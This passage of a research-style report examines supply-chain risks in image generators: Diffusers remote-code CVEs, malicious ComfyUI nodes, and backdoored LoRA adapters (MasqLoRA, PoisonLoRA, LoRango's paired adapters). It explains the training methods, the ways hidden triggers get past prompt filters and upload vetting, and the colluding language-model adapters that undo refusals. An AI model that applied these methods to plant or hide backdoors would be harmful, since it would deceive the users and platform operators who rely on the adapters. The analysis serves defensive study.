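To exploit CVE-2026-45804, an attacker had to change the repository after Diffusers fetched the configuration and before it requested the remaining files. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the two requests, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) gives about 0.5. An attacker could hardly hit one chosen victim, but might catch some users of a popular repository by changing it repeatedly. If 10,000 people a day downloaded it for the first time, spread evenly over the day, and the gap was 0.3 seconds, the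 attacker would catch an average of one person for every 29 changes. The attack did not work on users who had pinned the download to a specific version or already had all the files.

These advisories all concern `from_pretrained`, and none lists loading a LoRA on its own as an affected path. Diffusers uses a different function, `load_lora_weights`, to add a LoRA to a generator already in memory. A user who loaded the base model from its original developer and then added a stranger's safetensors LoRA was therefore not exposed through these flaws. The risk was greater with merged models, because people often publish a base model with a LoRA merged into it as a complete repository, which others load with `from_pretrained`.

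Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers fixed all three CVEs. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates it to 1 May. Hugging Face moved the check into the function that loads every custom Python file, whether from a local folder or the internet. The check now applies to the code about to run, so differences between two readings of the repository no longer matter.

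There is no sign that anyone used the flaws against real victims. The assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-44827* (2026), dated 14 May, records a proof of concept, or working attack code, but no active exploitation.

The safeguard has since needed further fixes. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the notes for version 0.41.0, released on 6 October, which made Diffusers select a single version of a repository at the start of loading. Version 0.42.1, released on 27 October, closed another way around `trust_remote_code`, which involved how Diffusers interpreted the library name that a repository gave for each component. A user who upgraded to 0.38.0 in May and stopped there would lack both changes.

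Zaban and Shani also reported a related flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. After a user had reviewed and approved a repository's code, the library could in some cases fetch a newer version. Transformers printed a warning but ran the new code anyway.

### ComfyUI nodes and pictures that contain workflows

ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, lets users build a workflow by connecting boxes called nodes, which do things like load a base model, apply a LoRA or save the picture. Strangers publish extra nodes, called custom nodes, as Python packages. ComfyUI imports every installed package when it starts, which runs the package's code with all the permissions of the user's account unless the user has isolated the program. An attacker doesn't need a pickle file or a flaw in a safeguard, because custom nodes are designed to run code.

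In June 2024 users discovered that ComfyUI_LLMVISION, a node package that offered access to language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, was stealing data. It installed altered copies of those companies' software libraries, which collected browser passwords, payment-card details and browsing history and sent them to a Discord server. A group calling itself NullBulge claimed responsibility. In May 2025 US prosecutors announced that a California man who had used that name would plead guilty to hacking. They said he had distributed a malicious program disguised as an AI art tool, used it to access a Disney employee's accounts, and downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of the company's data.

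A node can also become dangerous without any action by its author. Several node packages, including the widely used Impact Pack, depended on Ultralytics, a library that detects objects such as faces in pictures. In December 2024, attackers exploited the project's automated publishing system to release versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with a hidden cryptocurrency miner. People who installed or updated one of these packages during that time could receive the miner through the official channel. The miner was in the library, so reading the node's own code would not have revealed it.

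Pictures are part of this supply chain because ComfyUI normally saves the workflow, the arrangement of nodes that made the picture, as text in the metadata of each PNG file it produces. Dragging the picture into the ComfyUI window displays the workflow but, by design, doesn't run it or install anything. If the workflow uses a node that the user doesn't have, ComfyUI marks that node as missing.

When a workflow loaded from a picture needs nodes the user doesn't have, an extension called ComfyUI-Manager can find and install them in a few clicks, so an attractive picture can lead people to install a malicious package. Running the workflow can also be dangerous if nodes that are already installed have security flaws. In December 2024 the security company Snyk disclosed flaws in two packages, Bmad Nodes and Ace Nodes, whose nodes ran text from the workflow as Python code (CVE-2024-21576 and CVE-2024-21577).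 A user with either package installed could run an attacker's code by opening a crafted picture and pressing the run button.

An ordinary image viewer doesn't act on the workflow text saved in a picture. Neither does ComfyUI when someone loads the picture as a reference image through the standard loading node, which passes on the pixels but not the workflow.

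## How hidden behaviour is trained into a single adapter

An adapter saved as safetensors can't run code when it loads, so an attacker who wants to control the pictures has to do it through the weights. Researchers first built such backdoors into whole generators. Zhai, Dong and colleagues (2023) developed BadT2I in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. It trains a base model on altered pictures and captions so that a trigger in the prompt makes the model add a patch of pixels, replace one object with another, or change the style, depending on the version. Later attacks needed less data. One used personalisation methods such as DreamBooth, which work from a few pictures, and another, EvilEdit, rewrote about 2% of the weights directly. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LoRA Betrays* that all of these attacks require the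 victim to download a compromised base model. Someone who gets the base model from its original developer avoids them, but may still load a stranger's adapter on top.

### A car adapter that draws cats

Lyu and colleagues' attack, MasqLoRA, hides a backdoor in a LoRA without changing the base model. *When LoRA Betrays*, their paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, presents it as the first attack to use a LoRA to backdoor a text-to-image model.

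In the main test, the adapter appears to be an ordinary one that draws cars. The prompt "a photo of a car" produces a car, but "a photo of a cool car" produces a cat, or in other versions a dog or a plane. These are harmless stand-ins for whatever an attacker might want to show, such as an advertisement or propaganda. People often put a word like "cool" in front of a noun, so an ordinary user could trigger the backdoor by accident.

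The simplest way to build such an adapter is to mix car pictures captioned "car" with cat pictures captioned "cool car" and train a LoRA in the usual way. When Lyu and colleagues tried this, "cool car" produced the target cat in only 5.4% of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL, a larger model in the same family. They attribute the low rates to "semantic conflict", in which the text encoder gives the two phrases similar features, so the car and cat pictures pull the weights in different directions for almost the same input.

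A single layer illustrates the problem. Let x be the features of "car" and x + d the features of "cool car", where d is a small difference. An adapter that changes the layer's weights by ΔW changes its output by

ΔW x for "car", and ΔW x + ΔW d for "cool car"

To keep cars looking normal, ΔW x must stay close to what a benign car adapter would add. ΔW d must then produce the whole change from car to cat. Because d is small, ΔW must respond very strongly to it, and ordinary training does not easily produce such an abrupt response. Lyu and colleagues compare a low-rank change to a low-pass filter, which lets gradual variation through and blocks sudden jumps.

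Low rank can't be the full explanation, because MasqLoRA also stores its changes as low-rank matrices and succeeds. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the successful adapter was nearly twice the size of the failed one (28 million parameters against 15 million), but on SDXL it was only about 17% larger and the gap in success was just as wide. The training goal seems to have mattered much more than size.

MasqLoRA does not try to teach the generator a new picture for "cool car". It redirects the phrase to something the base model can already draw:

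T′("cool car") ≈ T("cat")

T is the original text encoder, and T′ is the text encoder with the adapter loaded. If T′("cool car") matches T("cat"), a user who types "cool car" gets a picture of a cat, because the denoising network receives the same features as it would for the prompt "cat".

Training combines three goals:

1. Clean pictures with ordinary captions preserve the advertised function.
2. For the trigger, training compares the direction of its features with those of "cat" and "car". It adjusts the adapter's text-encoder weights until the trigger points towards "cat" and away from "car".
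3. For the cat pictures, mistakes at the noisiest steps count more than mistakes at later ones. The early steps settle the overall shape of a picture, which is where a cat and a car differ most.

This method raised the success rate to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. When the researchers switched off the second goal, the rate was low, which supports their account of why plain training fails. When they made that goal too strong, the change spread to the neighbouring word, and "car" also produced cats. The shift in the meaning of "cool" leaves a measurable trace in the text encoder that a tester could look for.

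The 99.8% figure measures how reliably one prompt works. For each of the three targets, Lyu and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures from "a photo of a cool car", changing only the random noise. The figure therefore doesn't cover prompts such as "a cool red car at sunset" or "a car parked outside a cool café". They also don't report how often "a photo of a car" produced a cat. Their evidence that the adapter otherwise behaves normally is a set of quality measures, such as the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score was 31.4 for the backdoored adapter and 32.4 for a clean one. Any damage to the advertised function was therefore small on average, but the adapter could still have produced an occasional cat from an ordinary prompt.

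### Unsafe pictures in style adapters

The attack succeeded less often when the team hid unsafe content in adapters for artistic styles. The team tested six styles, including oil painting, pixel art and cyberpunk, and six kinds of content, including nudity, gore and self-harm. Across the 36 combinations, the attack succeeded in 75.1% to 88.1% of pictures, all made with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The cyberpunk adapter had both the lowest success rate, for horror, and the highest, for deformity.

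A style affects the whole picture, so it may interfere more with the hidden content than a car does with a cat. Styles are also harder to score, because people are more likely to disagree about whether a picture counts as horror than about whether it shows a cat. Lyu and colleagues report that the styles did not noticeably suffer, but they give quality scores for the backdoored adapters without matching scores for clean ones, so readers can't check how much changed.

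The trigger in this test was "high-quality", a phrase many people add to their prompts out of habit, so an adapter that drew gore in response would attract complaints almost at once. The results show that a style adapter can contain such a backdoor, but an attacker who wanted it to last would need a rarer phrase, which fewer people would type.

### Hijacked words and secret keys

*Customization under Fire*, by Chen and colleagues, addresses this trade-off with two attacks, together called PoisonLoRA. In concept hijacking, ordinary users trigger the hidden behaviour with an everyday word. In task injection, the behaviour appears only when somebody enters a secret string.

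For concept hijacking, the attacker copies the function of a popular adapter. The original adapter, called the teacher, generates fewer than 20 clean pictures. The attacker makes altered copies of these, for example with a brand's logo, and adds a chosen word to their captions. The attacker then trains a new adapter on both sets. It learns to match the teacher's noise predictions on ordinary prompts, so its pictures have the style that users expect, and to reproduce the altered pictures when a prompt contains the chosen word. In one scenario "sportswear" brings up a Nike logo, and in another "sexy" adds a web address of the kind a phishing site might use.

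The phishing scenario has a practical weakness because victims cannot click an address in a picture and would have to type it in. Chen and colleagues also describe a version with a QR code that offers free items to players of a popular game. This would be easier to follow, but it was not among the four scenarios they measured. A hidden logo needs no action from the user, since the advertiser benefits whenever somebody looks at the picture.

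Task injection starts from an existing adapter and edits its weights without any pictures. The attack changes the matrices that turn text features into keys and values in the cross-attention layers, so that, approximately,

W̃s = Wf, and W̃c = Wc

W is a key or value matrix with the clean adapter applied, and W̃ is the same matrix after the edit. The vector s holds the features of the secret string, f those of a forbidden word such as "nude", and c those of an ordinary prompt. The first condition makes the secret string act like the forbidden word, and the second keeps every ordinary prompt working as before.

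A hosted service that checks prompts for forbidden words would find only a meaningless string. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could sell the string to people who want to make prohibited pictures on someone else's service. Users who download the adapter for its style would not be the targets and would have no reason to notice the attack. Like MasqLoRA, the method works by redirection, so it depends on what the base model can already draw. If a developer had thoroughly removed a kind of content from the base model, a new name for it would probably unlock little.

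For one adapter, ordinary LoRA training took 293 seconds, concept hijacking took about 17 to 25 minutes, and task injection took 17 seconds. Neither attack requires enough computing to deter anyone who can already train a LoRA at home.

### Why the attack trains for the worst case

An adapter's creator doesn't know how people will use it. Users may turn the scale factor down, load the adapter with a different version of the base model, or merge it with other adapters. Each choice alters the final weights and might disable a backdoor that works only with the creator's settings.

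Chen and colleagues reduce these possibilities to one problem. As before, let W be a layer's original weights, a the strength of the adapter and ΔW the change it stores. If the user's base model differs by δW and the strength differs by δa, the layer's weights become

W + δW + (a + δa)ΔW = W + a(ΔW + ε), where ε = (δW + δa ΔW) / a

The right-hand side is the author's original setup with a slightly different adapter, so any change to the base model or the scale has the same effect as some error ε in the adapter's numbers. For example, if a user keeps the base model and lowers the scale from 1 to 0.7, ε is −0.3ΔW, which is equivalent to shrinking every number in ΔW by 30%.

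The attacker can then train against the most harmful error of limited size:

minimise over ΔW: the maximum of L(W + a(ΔW + ε)) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

L is a score that rises when the hidden behaviour fails or the advertised behaviour changes, and ρ is the largest error that the attacker prepares for. Finding the worst error exactly at each step would take too long, so the attacker approximates it by moving the adapter's weights a short way in the direction that raises L fastest. The attacker then works out how to lower L from there and applies that correction to the original weights. Repeating this tends to produce weights that still work well when slightly disturbed. Developers use nearly the same technique to make honest models more reliable.

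The calculation does not protect against errors larger than ρ, and the shortcut only approximates the worst one. The attack still seems to work on other community versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The team made its poisoned adapters for one such version, DreamShaper, and tested them on three others through Civitai's generation service. The logo appeared in 94% to 99% of pictures and the web address in 94% to 100%. On Liblib, with four other versions, the logo appeared in 83% to 100% of pictures and the address in 87% to 93%.

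Lowering the scale factor had a much stronger effect. The following success rates are for one adapter, which draws in an anime line-art style.

| Scale factor | Nike logo | Web address | Sexual images | Bloody images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 0% | 48% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues describe the attack as robust across typical scale factors, but the web address never appeared at a scale of 0.7, an ordinary setting. At 1.5, it appeared even in 66% of pictures whose prompts did not contain the hijacked word. A user still can't rely on a low scale for protection, because an attacker could enlarge the adapter's weights before uploading it.

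### How often PoisonLoRA worked

The main experiment covered four scenarios with five adapters each. Every success rate is based on 500 pictures, made from 50 captions with ten noise patterns for each.

| Scenario | What sets it off | Range over five adapters | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nike logo | "sportswear" and the adapter's advertised trigger word | 91.2–96.4% | 92.7% |
| Web address | "sexy" and the adapter's advertised trigger word | 86.4–97.8% | 93.4% |
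| Sexual images | A secret string | 84.8–99.2% | 88.9% |
| Bloody images | A secret string | 90.0–100% | 97.0% |

The abstract of *Customization under Fire* claims success rates of "approximately 100%" on Civitai and Liblib across four scenarios. The mean over all 20 combinations in the main experiment was 93%, and only one combination reached 100%. The team generated those pictures on its own computers. On the two platforms, it tested only the logo and the web address, because sexual and bloody pictures would have broken the sites' rules. Some of these platform tests reached 100%, but others were as low as 77%.

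The result also depends on the rest of the prompt. With one fantasy-art adapter, the web address appeared in 97.8% of pictures when the prompt included the adapter's advertised trigger word, and in 10.8% without it. This would matter little to an attacker, since people who download an adapter for its style normally use that word. Task injection sometimes showed the opposite pattern. With the line-art adapter, the secret string produced bloody images 98% of the time on its own, but 28.4% alongside the advertised trigger word. The buyer of a secret string could avoid this by leaving out the trigger word.

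The 92.7% rate for the Nike logo is far higher than the rate without the attack. DreamShaper drew the logo in 13.8% of sportswear pictures with no adapter loaded, and in between 4.4% and 11% with clean adapters. Because the logo sometimes appears without an attack, a single logo doesn't prove an attack, and Chen and colleagues note that an attacker could dismiss it as a quirk of the generator.

Other training methods did little better than chance in the same setting. Chen and colleagues adapted several earlier attacks to LoRA, along with plain poisoned training, and gave each 50 training pictures, ten of them poisoned. None produced the logo in more than 7.4% of generated pictures, which is within the range for clean adapters. Plain poisoned training produced sexual images about 1% of the time and never produced bloody images or the web address.

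Lyu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that plain poisoning fails in image adapters, but their results do not show that it always fails. Both teams used it as a baseline for their own method, so neither had much reason to make it work as well as possible. Ordinary LoRAs learn to connect a made-up word with a new subject from a handful of pictures, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data is enough to backdoor LoRAs for language models reliably.

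A backdoor also has to remain inactive when its trigger is absent. In the main experiment, which used a scale factor of 1, the backdoored adapter produced the hidden behaviour without the trigger at most six percentage points more often than the clean adapter did. On the platforms, the rate varied with the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise at each step. The web address never appeared by accident with any of the five samplers tested. Among pictures that should not have contained the Nike logo, it appeared in 8% to 24% on Civitai and 12% to 27% on Liblib. A user who saw the logo in a quarter of unrelated pictures might well become suspicious.

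A user could not have told which adapter was safe by looking at the quality of a few ordinary pictures. Human judges chose the picture they preferred from pairs made on Civitai, one with a clean adapter and one with a poisoned adapter, using the same prompt and starting noise. The poisoned adapters won between 40% and 60% of the comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

### The uploads to Civitai and Liblib

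To test whether the platforms would stop such a file, Chen and colleagues uploaded their logo and web-address adapters to both sites. Neither site flagged any upload during vetting. The adapters then ran on the sites' own generation services, where the hidden content appeared as intended. On Civitai, the team tested five poisoned adapters in each scenario and generated 100 pictures with each adapter. The logo appeared in 96% to 100% of the pictures and the web address in 85% to 100%.

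For ethical reasons, the team kept the uploads private and deleted them immediately after the tests. The experiment shows that the checks at upload missed the backdoors and that the services would run them, but it can't show how long a public copy would have lasted. Nobody outside the team could try the adapters, comment or report a strange picture, and a site might examine a public listing more closely than a private file. Chen and colleagues make no claim about later scans, moderation or user reports. They told both platforms about the problem twice. Both acknowledged the reports but gave no details of any plan to fix it.

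A separate pilot tested whether an unknown uploader could attract users. The team published harmless variants of popular LoRAs, which gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours, then deleted them so that they would not take attention from the originals. The pilot is evidence about seeding, the first stage of an attack, in which a file has to reach some users. It suggests that an uploader without an established reputation can get a look-alike to perhaps a hundred people in a day.

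It provides no evidence that a poisoned adapter has spread. A download count also doesn't show how many people loaded the file, kept it, or would have typed the hijacked word. If 100 people each made 50 pictures and one prompt in 200 mentioned sportswear, the trigger would occur in about 25 prompts and a logo would appear in most of those pictures. That would be of little use to an advertiser unless the adapter became far more popular. For task injection, the number of downloads hardly matters, because the attacker needs only one copy on a service that will run it.

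### Judges, older models and a second measurement

AI systems did most of the scoring in both studies. Lyu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide whether a picture showed the target. This is easy for cats and cars but harder for horror or deformity, and they report no comparison with human judgements.

Chen and colleagues scored the pictures with GPT-4o, along with a nudity detector and a captioning model for the unsafe ones, and compared the automatic results with human labels on 500 pictures. The automatic judges wrongly counted a success in at most 2% of cases. They missed real successes more often, in up to 14% of cases for sexual images. In the main scoring, people carefully rechecked the pictures marked as failures but only skimmed those marked as successes. This corrects misses more readily than false successes, so it may raise the reported success rates slightly, but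 false successes were so rare in the check that the effect is unlikely to change the overall findings.

The choice of base model is a bigger limitation. Chen and colleagues attacked only adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Lyu and colleagues tested only that model and SDXL. Most of the adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed were for FLUX models, and few were for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

*LoRango* (2026) partly checks MasqLoRA. It presents a rival attack and reruns several older ones on SDXL for comparison. The judge is again Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each method is tested with 3,000 pictures.

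| Attack | What it alters | Lyu and colleagues | *LoRango*, on SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Base model | 75.2% (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 54.1% |
| Personalisation | Base model | 82.5% (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 89.6% |
| EvilEdit | Base model | 98.3% (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 73.2% |
| MasqLoRA | Adapter only | 99.6% (SDXL) | 90.3% |

Only the last row compares results on the same base model. The failure rate there is 9.7% in the second measurement, about 24 times the 0.4% in the first. Both used the same judge, so the difference probably comes from how each team trained the adapter or from the targets and prompts it chose. Researchers who propose a new attack have little incentive to tune an older one, which applies to both *LoRango* and the comparisons in *When LoRA Betrays*. The second measurement still confirms the main claim, since a backdoor that works nine times out of ten is serious.

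MasqLoRA did much worse on newer models. *LoRango* reports that it succeeded in 4 of 20 pictures (20%) on Stable Diffusion 3 and 5 of 20 (25%) on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX. With so few pictures, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 8% to 42% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 11% to 47% for FLUX.1-schnell. Even the upper ends are far below the results on SDXL.

The low rates may have to do with the text encoders. MasqLoRA works mainly by changing the features that the encoder produces. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine encoders of different kinds, so if the attack changes the features from some, the others might still carry the prompt's original meaning. *LoRango* does not test this explanation. An attacker who designed a backdoor for these models from the start might do better. *LoRango*'s own attack, which needs two adapters, reached 80% on FLUX in the same small test.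 These results give reason to doubt that the 99.8% rate holds for the adapters people now use most, but they don't show that those adapters are safe.

### Whether anyone has used such an adapter

Lyu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *LoRango* report no confirmed case of a backdoored image adapter outside research. The malicious files described in the previous section ran code or tricked people into running it, and none relied on a hidden response in an image adapter's weights.

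The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. A backdoor triggered by a secret string leaves no sign in ordinary pictures, and the platforms don't search weights for one. The header search by Africa and colleagues could also miss such a backdoor, because task injection edits an existing adapter's weights directly and need not leave a training record.

Cases may also be rare because someone who wants prohibited pictures can often run a generator at home, where no service checks the prompt. Hawkins and colleagues also found many openly listed models of identifiable people. A secret string is mainly useful to someone who depends on a hosted service with filters, or who wants to embarrass its operator. As platforms remove more of the openly listed models, people may have more reason to hide functions inside innocent-looking adapters.

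Covert advertising has a clearer commercial motive but is harder to keep secret, because it works only if many people see the result. If a popular adapter added a logo whenever a prompt contained a particular word, the same logo would appear in thousands of published pictures. Somebody might notice the pattern, but to prove it was deliberate they would have to compare the adapter with a clean version under the same prompts, and the clean version may not be available.

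## What changes when adapters are merged or loaded together

Most of the tests described so far used one adapter at a time, but users often load or merge several. Combining adapters could weaken a backdoor in one of them, but it could also produce behaviour that none of them has alone.

### Why a backdoor can survive

Because the changes from two LoRAs add up, a layer with input x computes

W′x = Wx + a₁B₁A₁x + a₂B₂A₂x

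Suppose the first adapter contains a backdoor and x holds the features of its trigger. The term a₁B₁A₁x is the same with or without the second adapter. In this layer, the second adapter interferes only through its own response to x, and if it was trained on something unrelated, that response may be too weak to hide the attacker's content. Each adapter also changes the inputs the other receives in later layers, so their combined effect on the picture is not exactly the sum of their separate effects.

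Lyu and colleagues stacked as many as four MasqLoRA adapters, which make a phrase such as "cool car" produce a different subject, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They also used the CLIP score to measure how well ordinary pictures matched their prompts.

| Adapters loaded | Object adapters: success | Object adapters: CLIP score | Style adapters: success | Style adapters: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
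| 1 | 99.8% | 31.2 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

Style adapters probably interfere with one another more because each changes the whole picture. Their CLIP scores also fell steeply, so a user who stacked four of them would have got poor pictures even without typing a trigger. It's unclear how much of that damage came from the backdoors, because there was no matching test of four clean style adapters.

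All the stacked adapters in this test had backdoors. A user is more likely to combine one poisoned adapter with several clean ones, and Chen and colleagues tested that case with PoisonLoRA. Their training method already covers this case, because adding a second adapter changes a layer's weights in the same way as switching to a different base model.

### Merge ratios and repeated remixes

Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned oil-painting adapter with a clean anime-style character adapter at three ratios. They tested each merge with either the hidden trigger alone or the trigger plus the words advertised on the two adapters' pages. The table gives the success rates.

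| Hidden content | Poisoned : clean | Hidden trigger alone | Plus the poisoned adapter's advertised word | Plus the clean adapter's advertised word | Plus both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 1 : 0.66 | 82.8% | 98.6% | 87.6% | 98.6% |
| Web address | 1 : 1 | 76.0% | 97.6% | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| Web address | 1 : 1.5 | 29.4% | 75.2% | 21.8% | 72.8% |
| Sexual images | 1 : 0.66 | 88.0% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 88.4% |
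| Sexual images | 1 : 1 | 80.4% | 83.2% | 86.6% | 83.0% |
| Sexual images | 1 : 1.5 | 46.4% | 48.4% | 53.2% | 50.2% |

Giving the clean adapter 1.5 times the weight of the poisoned one cut the success rate sharply. For the web address, the rate fell to 29.4%, but including both advertised words in the prompt raised it to 72.8%, recovering most of the loss. The higher figure is a better guide to what users would see, because people normally include both words when they use a merged adapter. The recovery came from the poisoned adapter's word, since the clean adapter's word alone left the rate at 21.8%. This is probably because the training captions for the web address included the poisoned adapter's word. The advertised words made little difference to the sexual images, which depend on a secret string that the attacker writes directly into the weights.

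A merge ratio doesn't show how strongly each adapter is applied. Averaging two adapters halves the strength of both, so the poisoned one acts as it would at a scale factor of 0.5. In the earlier scale test, on a line-art adapter, the web address never appeared at that setting. In the equal merge, it appeared in 97.6% of pictures when the prompt included the poisoned adapter's word, the same rate as for that adapter on its own. The equal merge therefore seems to have kept the poisoned adapter at or near full strength.

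The same uncertainty affects the test of repeated remixing. Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned adapter with a clean one, merged the result with another, and so on, always at equal ratios. They made 100 pictures on Civitai at each stage from two remixes to five. The Nike logo and the web address appeared every time their triggers did. They say in the abstract that the attack survives "more than 5" remixes, but they report results only up to five.

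If each remixer had averaged the old file equally with a new adapter, the poisoned share would have halved with each merge, falling to 1/32, or about 3%, after five. A 100% success rate at that strength is hard to believe given how much a lower scale factor weakened the same attacks, so the test more likely represents people who add each new adapter at full strength. Averaging would probably weaken the backdoor, but it would also weaken the style remixers wanted to keep, so they might turn the strength back up.

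Without the trigger, the remixed adapters still produced the logo in 7% of pictures after two remixes and 14% after three, but in none after four or five. They never produced the web address without the trigger. The adapter doesn't copy itself, though Chen and colleagues call its spread through remixes "virus-like". Somebody has to choose the file, merge it and upload the result at every step.

### When the second adapter is the trigger

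In the tests above, the other adapters could only interfere with the backdoor. *LoRango*, a paper from September 2026, instead describes an attack in which a second adapter activates the hidden behaviour. An earlier paper on language models, *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026), describes pairs of adapters that left a model's refusals largely intact when used separately but made it comply with most harmful requests when combined.

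The image attack splits the work between a Signature adapter and a Payload adapter. Each starts as an ordinary LoRA and keeps its advertised function, such as a style or a material. Users load both with standard software and type a normal prompt, with no secret word. Neither adapter reads the other's file, and they interact only through the numbers passing through the denoising network:

1. The Signature adds a faint pattern, its code, to the activations (the intermediate results inside the network) at several layers.
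2. The Payload contains a reader, a set of weights that responds strongly to its partner's code and hardly at all to other patterns.
3. The Payload also contains two branches that push the picture in opposite directions. Without the code, they almost cancel.
4. When the reader detects the code, it shifts one branch. The branches no longer cancel, and the remainder steers the picture towards the attacker's target.

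The shift takes place in a kind of layer called GEGLU, which the base model already has:

GEGLU(h) = V(h) × GELU(G(h))

The layer computes the values V and the gates G from the same features h. GELU turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. A gate can therefore shut a value off or let it through, and a small shift in the gate changes how much gets through.

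*LoRango* gives an approximate formula for what remains of the Payload's two branches at one layer:

R = u [φ(b + δ) − φ(b)]

Here φ is GELU, u is the change that the Payload can make, b is the normal gate level, and δ is the shift caused by the code. Using the made-up values b = 1 and u = 1, if the user loads only the Payload, δ is 0 and the two terms are equal, so R = 0. If the matching Signature is also loaded and shifts the gate by 1, R = 1.95 − 0.84 = 1.11. A Signature from another pair might shift it by only 0.02, and R would be about 0.02. If the user loads only the Signature, there are no branches to release, so u and R are both 0.

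The combined weights are W plus the Signature's change plus the Payload's change. The outputs don't simply add, because the network applies multiplications and nonlinear functions between layers. In the formula, R depends on u multiplied by a quantity that is zero unless δ is present. The Payload supplies u and the Signature supplies δ, so neither file produces the effect alone.

A tester can isolate such an effect by making four pictures with the same prompt and starting noise, and measuring some feature y in each:

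I = y(both) − y(Signature) − y(Payload) + y(neither)

If the adapters' effects simply added, I would be zero, but in the example above it is 1.11. Ordinary adapters also interact to some extent, which is one reason two attractive styles can look bad together. Here, however, the attacker trains the interaction towards a chosen result.

The attack also requires b to stay almost constant from picture to picture, or an ordinary prompt could upset the balance. A normalisation step just before the GEGLU layer makes this possible by letting the Payload read a combination of features that hardly changes. The cancellation that cleans up the Payload's final output mainly keeps each adapter looking normal on its own. Without it, matched pairs still succeeded in 97% of pictures, but the difference between a single adapter's pictures and those of its clean original grew about 14-fold.

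### How well the paired attack worked

The main test used 3,000 pictures for each combination.

| Loaded | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Either clean original | 0% | 0% |
| Signature alone | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Payload alone | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Matched pair | 97.9% | 98.7% |

The single-adapter rates are low but not zero. If the chance were the same for every picture, a tester who made 100 pictures with the SDXL Signature alone would have about a 94% chance of seeing the target at least once. The tester would probably notice a nude figure from a landscape adapter, but could mistake a slightly different material or style for normal variation.

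The team tested whether the wrong partner could activate a Payload by making four pairs and trying all 12 mismatched combinations, with 100 cases each. The target appeared in 6 of the 1,200 cases, or 0.50%. With eight pairs, it appeared in none of 5,600 mismatched cases, but each adapter on its own altered ordinary pictures about twice as much as in the four-pair set.

Unrelated adapters did not reliably block the attack. With four of them loaded alongside a matched pair, the attack succeeded 99% of the time at changing the subject, 95% at changing a material, 95% at disrupting the structure of the scene and 87% at changing the style. As with MasqLoRA, interference affected style changes most. The pairs made for SDXL also worked on RealVisXL, a community version of that model, in 95% to 100% of pictures. The attack was less reliable with unsafe content, where 17 of 24 combinations of behaviour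 and content reached 80% success.

The evidence for newer models comes from only 20 pictures per model. The attack succeeded in 19 of 20 on Stable Diffusion 3 (95% confidence interval about 76% to 99%) and 16 of 20 on FLUX.1-schnell (about 58% to 92%). The attack can work on these models, but the samples are too small to establish how reliably.

One of the team's checks also raises a question about the scoring. When the researchers confined the interaction to a single layer, the pictures moved towards the target by an average of only 0.001 on a CLIP-based measure, no more than some mismatched pairs did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AI judge, still counted 46% of them as successes. The judge may have been too lenient with that target, or large movements in both directions may have cancelled out in the average. The evidence for the full attack is stronger, because the average movement was 0.085 and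 the judge counted 99% of the pictures as successes.

### The number of pairs and the attacker's problem

A reviewer who tests adapters one at a time has little chance of understanding what a matched pair does. Testing every pair takes far more work, because n adapters form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 1,000 adapters, that is

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs

At 100 pictures per test, checking 1,000 adapters one at a time takes 100,000 pictures, while checking every pair takes almost 50 million. The next upload adds another 1,000 pairs. The 63,288 image LoRAs in the survey by Africa and colleagues would form about 2 billion pairs, although many of these would combine adapters that need different base models and could not work together. An attack split across three files would be even harder to find, since 1,000 adapters form about 166 million groups of three.

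Reviewers might save some of this work by testing adapters in groups. Matched pairs still worked with four unrelated adapters present, so a reviewer could load six adapters at once and cover 15 pairs in a single test. Covering all 499,500 pairs would then take at least 33,300 groups. But the pictures would be hard to judge with six adapters changing them at once.

The attack works only if users load both files together, on a compatible base model and at suitable strengths. *LoRango* assumes that they do and doesn't measure how often it would happen. If a user chose two of 1,000 adapters at random, the chance of getting one particular pair would be 1 in 499,500. So the attacker would have to promote the files together, for example as a character and a matching art style, which would give reviewers a reason to test them as a pair. If the attacker merged them into one file, users wouldn't need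 to find both, but an ordinary test of that file would then show the hidden behaviour.

The attack is also easy to notice because it has no trigger word. Once both files are loaded, a matched pair changes almost every picture, whereas a backdoor tied to a rare phrase can stay inactive for months. Users who noticed would probably remove one of the adapters and might warn others about the combination. The pair would suit an attacker who needs only a few pictures before anyone reacts, or someone who deliberately loads both adapters to make prohibited images on a service that has checked each file separately.

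## How an altered reference image changes the output

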